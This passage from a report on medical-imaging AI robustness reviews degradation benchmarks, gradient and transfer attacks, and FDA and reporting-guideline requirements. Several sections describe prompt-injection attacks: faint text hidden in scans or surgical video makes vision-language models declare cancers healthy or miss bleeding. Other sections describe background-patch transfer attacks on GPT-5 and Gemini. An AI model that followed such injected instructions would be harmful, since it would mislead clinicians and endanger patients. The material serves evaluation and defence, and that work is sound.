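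The largest test is *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which covers 40 models, 18 kinds of degradation and 24,894 questions. Three radiologists set the severity levels so that diagnostic features stay intact at the mild level, and diagnosis is difficult but still possible at the severe level. They also removed images in which the degradation had destroyed the evidence, so a wrong answer is more clearly due to the model than it is in MedMNIST-C.

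Average accuracy on degraded images was 58.8%, 3.6 points below the clean figure. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, motion by 4.6, and artefacts from the scanning process, such as those from an MRI scan with too few measurements, by 5.4. Accuracy fell faster between the mild and severe levels than between clean and mild. The models' confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, did not fall correspondingly.

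The 3.6-point loss is smaller than the 7 to 20 points in MedMNIST-C, but the two tests used different severities and tasks. Many of the questions concern anatomy or treatment rather than diagnosis. On diagnostic questions the 40 models lost 2.2 points, but their average accuracy was 28.8% when each type of question was scored separately, so many of them were already failing. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five vision-language models and also found that the loss depends on the task. Performance fell by less than 7% when models described an image, but by more than 60% when fine-tuned models had to locate something in it.

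### Gradient attacks

Attacks on pixels also work on models that read both images and text. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families and about 89,000 medical images with questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD, a robustness gap of at least 70 points. Guessing among four answers would also be right 25% of the time, so a more thorough attack might lower accuracy further. The abstract doesn't state a perturbation budget, so these figures are hard to compare with results for single-task classifiers.

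Pramana and colleagues then applied adversarial training in two stages. In the first, the model learned to give the correct answer and reasoning for images altered by PGD. In the second, a separate model scored the quality of the reasoning, PGD altered the image to lower that score, and training raised it again. Accuracy under PGD rose to 84.5%, though this figure may be too high because training also used PGD. Models that wrote out their reasoning withstood attacks better than those that answered directly.

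The weights of commercial models are private, so an outside attacker has to rely on transfer, which means building the attack on other models and hoping it also works on the target. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four public image-and-text models to attack six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method changes only patches of background outside the diseased area, by up to 16 brightness levels. It adjusts these patches until the public models represent them much as they represent a white picture with a false diagnosis written on it. A further term in the loss draws the model's attention away from the lesion.

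An AI judge scored how far each answer had moved to a false but plausible diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Budget in brightness levels | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

These scores suggest that Gemini was harder to mislead than the small Qwen model, which may be because Gemini is more capable or has less in common with the substitutes. The scores are not error rates, so they don't show how much accuracy fell. A budget of 16 levels is also large for a medical image, since white-box attacks on undefended single-task classifiers often need only one level.

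### When words change the diagnosis

The wording of a prompt can change the answer even when nobody intends it to. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, asked four models to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans of 90 patients. They then swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two diagnoses. The table shows how often the answer changed on two types of scan, counting changes to or from "unsure":

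| Model | Contrast-enhanced T1 scans | T2 scans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.1% | 67.8% |

A single-task classifier has no prompt, so it can't fail in this way. The models also relied on the images less than their answers implied. When Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, models still named a tumour type in up to 76% of cases.

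The required answer format also affects results. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged strong noise in 63% of brain scans when it could answer freely, but in only 5% when it had to follow a fixed format. Damage to the prompt's wording can be worse than a badly chosen answer format. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports that MedGemma was 92% accurate on retinal photographs when the researchers blacked out parts of the prompt but left its descriptions intact, and 25% accurate when they blacked those out too.

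An attacker can exploit this dependence on text through prompt injection, which means slipping an instruction into something the model reads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected 18 images of obvious, confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image. Some of the text inside images was too faint or small for people to notice easily. The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed:

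| Model | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

This attack needs no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of machine learning. Clusmann and colleagues tried to prevent it by telling the models to behave ethically and by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instructions reduced its rate of successful injections from 65% to 28%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only three images of each type, and it couldn't measure false alarms because it included no healthy patients.

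In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on surgical videos with false text on the screen. The text made models miss visible bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. On clips without bleeding, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% under attack. Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results on clips with bleeding. Qwen's accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67%, while that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 50% to 37%. Each of these figures comes from about ten clips.

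### Size, medical training and newer models

Liu and colleagues' results make it possible to compare models of different sizes and ages on the same degraded images:

| Model | Accuracy on degraded images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 43.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion weights | 53.0% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 55.8% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 4.5 |
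| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.7% | 4.2 |

The largest Qwen model was 12 points more accurate than the smallest but lost slightly more accuracy to degradation. As a share of clean accuracy, the loss fell only from about 9% in the smallest model to 8% in the largest. Medical training made no clear difference either. Specialised medical models and commercial models both lost 3.6 points on average, and other open models lost 3.7. In Khoramfar and colleagues' study, the only medical model was by far the least stable.

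Larger models and broader pretraining have raised accuracy on both good and bad images but have not narrowed the gap between them much. The evidence on worst-case accuracy is more limited. Pramana and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion weights, and we can't tell from Ghosh and colleagues' transfer attack how GPT-5 or Gemini would perform against an attacker who had their weights.

Resistance to injected text seems to have improved between Gemini generations, but accuracy still falls far too much for use in an operating theatre. When false text stayed on screen throughout Zhang and colleagues' videos, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model's answers sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

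Results on older models can go out of date quickly. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision (November 2023) scored 45% on that exam and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scored 70%. Gemini 3 Pro improved further at reading the images, but GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than with the question text alone. A model that relies mostly on the text may look robust to poor images because it makes little use of them.

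The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4. Khoramfar and colleagues tested it on reordered, reworded and missing information, but not on noise, gradient attacks or injected instructions.

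## Should worst-case accuracy be reported, and how?

Developers should probably report worst-case accuracy for models that classify images submitted by anyone who could gain from a wrong answer, such as a clinic that bills an insurer. For a model that classifies only a hospital's own scans, accuracy on poor-quality images matters more, because such images arrive every day. Both figures are easy to get wrong, and the main reporting guidelines for medical AI contain little about attacks.

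### The case for reporting

Clean accuracy is an average, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that aggregate accuracy may hide failures in individual cases and in some groups of patients. For example, a model could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for all of the 1% who have a pacemaker. Fixing that fault would raise the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a buyer comparing averages would hardly notice the fault.

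Models with similar clean accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack. The five networks in Rodriguez and colleagues' study had almost the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy on attacked chest X-rays ranged from 0.4% to 88.4%.

Buyers can compare classifiers on worst-case accuracy only if someone publishes it. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) argues that hospitals should treat AI as radiotherapy departments treat their equipment, which can badly injure patients if it fails. Vendors would disclose how they address robustness, and hospitals would run their own quality checks. The paper suggests that adversarial examples could help with both. But the most informative test, a white-box attack, requires the model's weights. Hospitals rarely have these, so the developer may be the only one able to run it.

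### The case against

A norm budget like "at most four brightness levels per pixel" doesn't correspond to anything clinical, such as a radiation dose, a scanner fault or a type of patient. So a doctor who reads that a model's worst-case accuracy is 42% can't work out how many patients it will harm.

The worst case may also never happen. Finlayson and colleagues, who favour some precautions, write that adversarial noise has "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". They think adversarial examples show that people can manipulate a model, not that it is inaccurate or unreliable in itself. If nobody attacks the model at a hospital, its worst-case accuracy is almost no help in predicting how well it will work there.

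Finally, publishing a single number encourages developers to tune their models to the test. If buyers compare models at ε = 4/255, developers can train for that budget and norm, and the gain in robustness may not extend to other image changes. For example, adversarial training did little to protect models from changes in contrast. Developers could also get a higher figure by testing with a weak attack. Even a real improvement in worst-case accuracy may lower clean accuracy, which matters to every patient.

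The objections about clinical meaning and tuning mostly apply to publishing one number on its own, and better measurement can partly answer them. The objection that attacks may never happen is harder to answer, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who supplies the images.

### If one image in a thousand is attacked

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 92% and a worst-case accuracy of 5%, and somebody attacks 0.1% of its images as effectively as possible. Then

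overall accuracy = 0.999 × 92% + 0.001 × 5% = 91.9%

Out of a million images, the model misclassifies 79,920 of the 999,000 unaltered ones and 950 of the 1,000 attacked ones. It would have misclassified about 80 of the attacked images without the attacks, so the attacks add about 870 mistakes, or about 1% of all its mistakes.

Opponents of reporting worst-case accuracy can point out that raising clean accuracy by a tenth of a point would prevent more mistakes than stopping every attack. A defence that lowered clean accuracy by two points would add about 20,000 mistakes and prevent at most 870.

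Supporters can reply that the weakness barely shows in the overall figure. If the model's worst-case accuracy were 90% instead of 5%, its overall accuracy would be 92.0%. A test on 5,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.75 points either way, so it couldn't reliably distinguish the two models. The attacker also chooses where the 950 mistakes fall. If they all came from one dishonest clinic, the insurer would approve nearly every claim the clinic had altered. An attacker who succeeds that often has a reason to send more images. If 10% of images were attacked, overall accuracy would fall to 83.3%.

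A hospital choosing a model for its own patients can reasonably use the 91.9% figure if it has good reason to think attacks are rare. An insurer needs to know the 5% figure, because the people sending it images decide how many to alter.

### If the images are poor

Now suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. On good images, the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On poor ones, sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity to 80%:

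| Result | All images good | All images poor |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 70 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1,980 |
| Healthy people cleared | 8,910 | 7,920 |
| Share of alarms that are cancers | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 79.9% |

Poor images lead to 20 more missed cancers and 990 more false alarms. The drop in accuracy, about 10 points, doesn't show how many of the extra errors are of each kind.

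Few programmes would have only poor images. If a fifth of the images were poor, both among people with cancer and among those without, the model would miss 14 cancers and raise 1,188 false alarms. A clinic can use its own records to estimate the share of its images that are poor, and from that predict the harm to its patients. Nobody has comparable records of attacks, which is the main reason to prioritise accuracy on poor images in most hospitals.

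### What went wrong in chest X-ray studies

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray models. Every paper used a single dataset, and nine tested only one architecture. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model, although Ghamizi and colleagues think full access is unrealistic. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with very few steps and small perturbation budgets.

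The reviewers then ran their own tests on six copies of one network, DenseNet-121, each trained on a different collection of X-rays. All had an average AUROC above 0.79. The table shows how often the disease that each model ranked first was correct under a white-box attack:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% |
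| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.6% |

The NIH model did best on NIH and CheXpert images but second worst on PadChest images. The ranking also depended on the score. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so Ghamizi and colleagues also compared each model's top three predictions with the correct diseases. By that measure, the PadChest model was the most robust on NIH images, with 34.9% against 21.4% for the NIH model. A developer could therefore make a model look better by choosing the dataset or the score.

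Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the NIH model is about ten times as robust as the CheXpert model. But their tables don't include the same score for unaltered images, so much of that difference may have existed before the attack. Attacks computed on other models left the CheXpert model with a score of 1.3% to 1.4% on NIH images, slightly less than the 1.6% under white-box attack, even though attackers without the weights normally do less damage. A plausible explanation is that this model rarely ranked the correct disease first even on clean images.

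The attack was probably too weak as well. In one test, the top-ranked disease was correct 3.8% of the time at a budget of half a brightness level and 8.1% at a larger budget. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that the attack's 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

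A second attack also suggests that the first was weak. It steered the NIH model towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it had predicted, and lowered the model's figure from 13.8% to 2.7%. For example, infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) often occurs with atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but rarely with pneumothorax. If both attacks had the same budget, a thorough search for any wrong answer would have found those errors too, so 13.8% was too high.

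Ghamizi and colleagues designed the second attack to reflect clinical risk, since confusing some diseases is more dangerous than confusing others. The aim is sensible, but how rarely two diseases occur together is only a rough guide to the harm from confusing them. Another possible guide they mention, whether the two need different treatment, seems closer to what matters to a patient.

### A success rate that hardly changed

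Curl and colleagues, in their April 2026 preprint, argue that testers should not rely only on attack success rate, the share of images that a model misclassifies after an attack. Across 3,500 combinations of dataset, models, attack and budget, the success rate had almost no correlation with the L2 norm of the perturbation or with two measures of image quality (at most 0.11 in either direction). When the budget grew from 2 to 32 brightness levels, the success rate of transfer attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers.

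Curl and colleagues take this as evidence that attack success and perturbation size capture different aspects of an attack. But the result could have simpler causes. The success rate seems to include the many images that these networks, which had not been trained on medical images, would have misclassified without an attack. Including them would keep the rate high at every perturbation budget.

The smallest budget tested, two brightness levels, was also too large to show much change. White-box attacks already succeeded on at least 93% of images at that budget, so the success rate had little room to rise. Many undefended medical models fail at one level or less, so the tests missed the most informative part of the range.

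Testers can avoid the first problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack:

success rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / (images right before the attack)

For the model with 92% clean accuracy and 5% worst-case accuracy, the success rate is (92 − 5)/92, or about 95%. If a model misclassified every image before the attack, the success rate would be undefined because the denominator would be zero, and the tester would notice the problem.

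The preprint's practical advice is still sound. Testers should report how much an attack changes the image as well as how often it works, because an attack that needs to change pixels by 32 brightness levels is much easier to see than one that needs to change them by two, even if both fool the model equally often.

### How to measure worst-case accuracy

A useful report begins with the threat model, because the same classifier can have very different scores against different attackers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* tested a malaria classifier compressed to run on mobile devices. It classified 97.9% of clean images correctly and held up against a single-step attack. Its accuracy was 81.0% when the attacker computed perturbations on another model and 0.00% under white-box PGD. Without a stated threat model, a manufacturer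 could truthfully report either figure as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The threat model should also state what the attacker wants. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary operations needs false positives, so the insurer should look at worst-case specificity. Someone who wants to hide a disease needs false negatives, which lower sensitivity. Testers should calculate worst-case sensitivity and specificity at the threshold doctors will use, and report how many images the system rejected.

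It is better to report worst-case accuracy at several budgets than at one. For an ordinary 8-bit image, a tester might start with a change of one brightness level and continue up to the largest change at which specialists can still make the correct diagnosis. Having specialists set that limit would give the budget some clinical meaning. It is also harder to tune a classifier for several budgets than for one, and if accuracy rises anywhere as the budget grows, the attack is too weak.

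The attack should be at least as strong as AutoAttack, which needs adjusting for models with only two possible answers. If the product includes a quality filter or a cleaning step, the tester should design an adaptive attack on the whole system. An independent tester would have less reason than the developer to stop at a weak attack.

Confidence intervals matter most for sensitivity, because most screening datasets contain few cancers. If a model finds 70 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 78%. In the screening example, a specificity of 80% among 9,900 healthy people is accurate to within one percentage point. Results for subgroups are less certain. If 20 of the patients with cancer are over 80 and the model finds 14 of their cancers, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance in which patients were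 included in the test. They don't account for an attack that was too weak to find the worst case, so the true worst-case figure could lie below the whole interval.

Many developers would have to improve their ordinary reporting before adding worst-case accuracy. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that papers on diagnostic AI often omit subgroup results, the uncertainty of their figures and the method used to choose the threshold.

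### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Researchers who publish on medical AI can follow several checklists, which groups of experts drew up by repeated voting. Four of them deal with robustness in some way, but none asks for worst-case accuracy:

| Guideline | Applies to | Poor images | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM, 2024 update | Papers on AI in medical imaging | Not named in the robustness item | Not mentioned in the checklist |
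| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Papers on prediction models | How users should handle poor-quality input | Not mentioned in the checklist |
| CONSORT-AI, 2020 | Reports of clinical trials | How the trial assessed and handled poor-quality input | Not mentioned in the checklist |
| FUTURE-AI, 2025 | AI tools from design to daily use | Tests under real-world variation | Protective measures and regular checks on them |

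Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, include an item called "Robustness or sensitivity analysis". In a one-sentence explanation, they ask researchers to test the model against "various assumptions or initial conditions". Researchers could arguably satisfy this item by retraining the model from different random weights, without altering any images. CLAIM also includes requests for measures of uncertainty and an analysis of incorrectly classified cases.

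The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has no item on robustness to noise or attack. Researchers following it should report "confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups", which worst-case figures need as much as clean ones. They should also report differences between hospitals, but only if they studied those differences.

CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, asks researchers to report how they identified and handled poor-quality input. The first wording of this item had the support of 77% of the experts, below the required 80%, but 97% supported a revised version. Another item asks for the results of any analysis of the system's errors, and researchers who did none must "justify why not". A similar rule could work for adversarial attacks, since the developer of a model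 that reads only a hospital's own scans might have a good reason not to test for them.

In *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations. One disputed proposal would have required systematic testing against adversarial attacks. Many of the experts saw this as a cybersecurity matter, so the group moved it from the robustness recommendations to the one on privacy and security. Under that recommendation, manufacturers and users should "implement and regularly evaluate measures" against attack. A company could follow it by testing its firewall without ever measuring how the model performs on an altered image.

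The robustness recommendations focus on the "variations of real world clinical practice" and suggest tests with synthetic noise and blurred images. Leaving deliberate attacks to cybersecurity suits hospitals better than insurers, because cybersecurity measures don't stop a dishonest clinic from altering its own images.

A new checklist item might also have little effect. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* found that only 12 of 118 eligible papers supplied a completed CLAIM checklist, while 70 mentioned following it but gave no proof. Adherence is better in randomised trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) found that 65 trials covered a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI items, although only 10 reported using the guideline. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the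 trials endorsed or required it.

### Whether to act before attacks appear

Finlayson and colleagues use the "procrastination principle" to discuss when to act. This is the idea that it is often better to leave a problem unsolved until it arises. They trace it to an argument in a 1984 paper on network design that users at the ends of a network should solve problems as they come up, instead of designers building in solutions in advance. This approach kept the early internet simple and flexible.

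Finlayson and colleagues think early action could at best make systems more resilient before attacks begin, and at worst commit regulators to a mistaken idea of the threat and to clumsy rules that slow development. They also warn that banning vulnerable models might do more harm than good, because the models could improve care for millions of people and adequate defences are not close. Instead they suggest small steps, such as hashing images and extending the existing rules for American hospital laboratories.

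Events since 2019 give some support to waiting. Seven years later, there is still no published record of an adversarial attack on a hospital's diagnostic model. The threat has also changed, and a rule written in 2019 might have focused on pixel noise and norm budgets. It would have missed text instructions placed inside an image, which can mislead newer models.

But the comparison with the internet has a weakness. Waiting works when people can fix a problem quickly once it appears, and Finlayson and colleagues themselves describe medical computer systems as "notoriously difficult to update". A successful attack may also look like an ordinary mistake, so hospitals and insurers might not know when to act.

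These arguments apply much more strongly to compulsory defences than to reporting. A required minimum for worst-case accuracy would push developers to give up clean accuracy for protection that many hospitals may never need. Measuring worst-case accuracy takes some computing time and expertise but does not change the model, and testers can change the method when the threat changes. Publishing the figures could help attackers find the weakest models. Where this is a serious concern, developers could give the figures to insurers and hospitals in confidence.

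## What does the US Food and Drug Administration ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers of diagnostic models to consider poor-quality images and deliberate attacks. But its testing recommendations for AI devices don't specify a minimum worst-case accuracy, a perturbation budget or which attacks to test. Those recommendations are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding. The binding requirement comes from a 2022 cybersecurity law, which requires manufacturers to have processes for keeping connected devices secure but doesn't specify how to test a model.

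### Three routes to the US market

A model that diagnoses disease from medical images is a medical device under US law, and its manufacturer usually has to send the FDA evidence before selling it. There are three main routes:

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | Plan to monitor performance after sale |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Not generally required |
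| De Novo request | The device is new in kind, but suitable controls can make it reasonably safe and effective | May become a requirement for that type of device |
| Premarket approval (PMA), for the highest risks | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | May be a condition of approval |

The last column comes from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the draft guidance on AI devices.

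In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, which need not use AI. The draft includes a sample summary for a fictional model that screens heart recordings for a disease. The model's sensitivity is 87%, compared with 82% for the predicate, and its specificity is 83%, compared with 81%. The comparison doesn't include performance on poor recordings or under attack. A manufacturer couldn't compare worst-case accuracy if nobody had measured it for the predicate.

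This kind of comparison could discourage manufacturers from adding defences. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by a few points, and if the fictional model's sensitivity fell by six points, it would be 81%, below the predicate's. The manufacturer could still argue that the devices were equivalent, but it would have to justify the lower sensitivity by a gain in robustness that the table doesn't show.

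The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. A classifier that an insurer uses solely to decide whether to pay a claim may not meet that definition. Insurers have some of the best reasons to want worst-case accuracy figures, but they may have to require them by contract.

### The part that is binding

FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, and "should" in it means recommended but not required. A manufacturer can take another approach if that approach satisfies the law.

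Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The section covers any "cyber device", which the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to connect it. A diagnostic model that receives scans over a hospital network would almost certainly qualify.

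The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Failing to maintain such processes is a prohibited act under the law that sets these requirements.

The duty covers adversarial examples only if they count as a cybersecurity threat. In the 2025 draft, the FDA lists altered inputs that deceive a model among the threats to AI devices, and presents its advice on them as help in complying with section 524B. A manufacturer that ignored adversarial examples would therefore be taking a legal risk. But "reasonable assurance" has no numerical threshold, so two manufacturers could both claim it with very different worst-case accuracies.

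The law's patching requirements also suit ordinary software better than neural networks. Manufacturers must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones as soon as possible. A programmer can often fix a faulty password check without affecting anything else, but the closest equivalent for adversarial examples is retraining, which may lower clean accuracy and usually leaves worst-case accuracy far below clean accuracy.

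### Poor images in the 2025 draft

The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025. Its section on validation, the testing that shows a device works as intended, has one sentence on robustness: manufacturers should assess the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. Motion blur, a noisier scanner and a badly lit photograph are reasonably foreseeable. The section doesn't list such changes, set their severity or specify how much accuracy a model may lose, so the manufacturer has to propose all of this and defend it to a reviewer.

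Following the FDA's other recommendations would reveal some weaknesses indirectly. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers should process test images only as they would be processed in real use, without extra cleanup. They should also break down results by site, by equipment such as camera brand and, where relevant, by the user's skill.

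These breakdowns can be imprecise. A manufacturer needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, unless it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A model could do badly on one old scanner, and the study might have too few scans from that machine to show it.

An appendix on performance testing comes closer to addressing corruption accuracy. It warns that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, changes in light and random noise, especially when they run on ordinary smartphones, as some skin lesion analysers do. It suggests a precision study, in which testers measure the same patient repeatedly and calculate how much the model's score varies, usually using the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

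Suppose a model flags a mole when its score is at least 0.50, and a nurse photographs each of two moles five times:

| | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Times flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole 1 | 0.55, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.038 | 7.6% | 3 of 5 |
| Mole 2 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.038 | 4.2% | 5 of 5 |

The standard deviations are equal, but only the first patient's result depends on which photograph the nurse uses. A precision study is therefore more informative if it also counts how often the answer changes. Even so, a model that gave every patient the same score would have perfect precision. The study can't show whether an answer is right because, as the FDA notes, testers don't establish the true diagnosis.

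### A worst case for rejected images

The same appendix does use the phrase "worst-case scenario", but for images that a device refuses to read. The FDA describes two hypothetical skin disease detectors, A and B, that use the same diagnostic model. A's quality filter rejects more photographs than B's, so A may look more accurate only because it skipped difficult cases that B had to attempt. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong.

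In Poschkamp and colleagues' German study, counting every missing result as a miss lowered IDx-DR's sensitivity from about 90% to 53%. The 53% is a lower bound on sensitivity across all the patients, however the model would have classified the missing images. It differs from worst-case accuracy in research on adversarial examples, which is measured on deliberately altered images. But it is easy to calculate and may be more useful for a screening programme.

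The draft's own sample summary doesn't follow this advice. It describes a fictional heart model that returns an error message when a recording fails the model's quality checks, and a validation study that excluded recordings with corrupt or missing signals. It doesn't include the number of rejected or excluded recordings, or a sensitivity that counts them as misses.

The FDA also recommends monitoring devices for problems after they are sold. A monitoring plan may cover shifts in the input data, corrupted data and changes in users' behaviour. Such monitoring could detect that a clinic's photographs were getting worse, but it would be less likely to detect a few well-chosen adversarial examples, because they would barely affect average performance.

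### Attacks in the 2025 draft

The draft's cybersecurity section lists seven threats to AI devices. One is model evasion, in which attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". This covers the adversarial examples described in earlier sections. The others include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model stealing, which could give an attacker the substitute model needed for a transfer attack.

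The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model. At a minimum, it wants malformed-input testing and penetration testing, though neither is certain to find adversarial examples.

Malformed-input testing, or fuzz testing, feeds a program broken or unexpected data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. A tester might send an image file with a missing header or an impossible width. An adversarial image is a valid file with ordinary dimensions and pixel values, so it would go unnoticed in such a test. Randomly changing the pixels wouldn't help much, because random noise rarely has the same effect as a perturbation computed to fool the classifier.

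In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system as an attacker would. They could attack the model with PGD or AutoAttack, but they could also test only passwords and network ports. The 2026 cybersecurity guidance recommends that reports on these tests state the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration and the methods. A reviewer could therefore see whether the testers had attacked the model itself, and request that test if they had not.

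To defend against evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs "conform to expected patterns". Input checks can stop a malformed file, but an attacker can design a perturbation to pass them. The draft's advice on evasion omits cryptographic hashes, which it mentions as a defence against data poisoning. Hashing scans at capture would help against evasion too.

The FDA warns that adversarial training may reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers that use it to explain how they manage the trade-off. A good explanation would give clean and worst-case accuracy, both with and without adversarial training. This request is the closest the draft comes to asking for worst-case accuracy. A manufacturer that did nothing about evasion would have no trade-off to explain, even if its model's worst-case accuracy were zero.

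Neither these passages nor the appendix on performance testing sets a worst-case accuracy or a budget, or names an attack. The sample documents at the end of the draft have no place for such figures.

The FDA has reason to leave the budget and attack unspecified. A budget suitable for a chest X-ray could erase the finding on another kind of image, and a named attack would soon be out of date. The FDA could still ask manufacturers to state the budget and attack they chose and to report the result. Its general advice on clinical studies would suit these tests well. Manufacturers should fix the protocol and pass mark in advance, keep the test data away from the developers, and compare the lower end of a confidence interval with the pass mark. In the sample summary, for example, the lower limit for sensitivity had to be at least 75%. A manufacturer could set a similar target for worst-case sensitivity.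 It could also discuss the attack and budget with the FDA before testing, through the agency's Q-Submission feedback programme.

### What the public would learn

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises. In the draft, it suggests that manufacturers include a model card, a short standard description of what a model does and how well it works. The example card in the draft has entries for sensitivity, specificity, confidence intervals, known failure modes and cybersecurity risks, but none for accuracy on degraded images or under attack.

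The completed card for the fictional heart model gives a sensitivity of 84% in the main validation study, and the accompanying summary breaks this down by race, age, hospital and recording device. For cybersecurity, it states only that the manufacturer did the testing and submitted the documents, so a hospital could not tell from it whether anyone had tried to fool the model.

Public summaries are therefore a poor way to count the authorised devices that have undergone adversarial testing. If a summary doesn't mention such a test, the manufacturer may never have run one, or the results may be in a confidential file. Summaries should be more informative about the number of test sites, since the FDA recommends describing the source of the validation data.

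Lawyers who advise manufacturers give some evidence about the confidential part of the process. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices since the draft appeared, including questions about products that don't connect to the internet. So the FDA's reviewers seem to be acting on these concerns before the guidance is final. However, the firm gives no numbers, and its examples (data management, data poisoning and access to personal data) don't show that reviewers regularly ask about altered images.

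### Is the draft about to become final?

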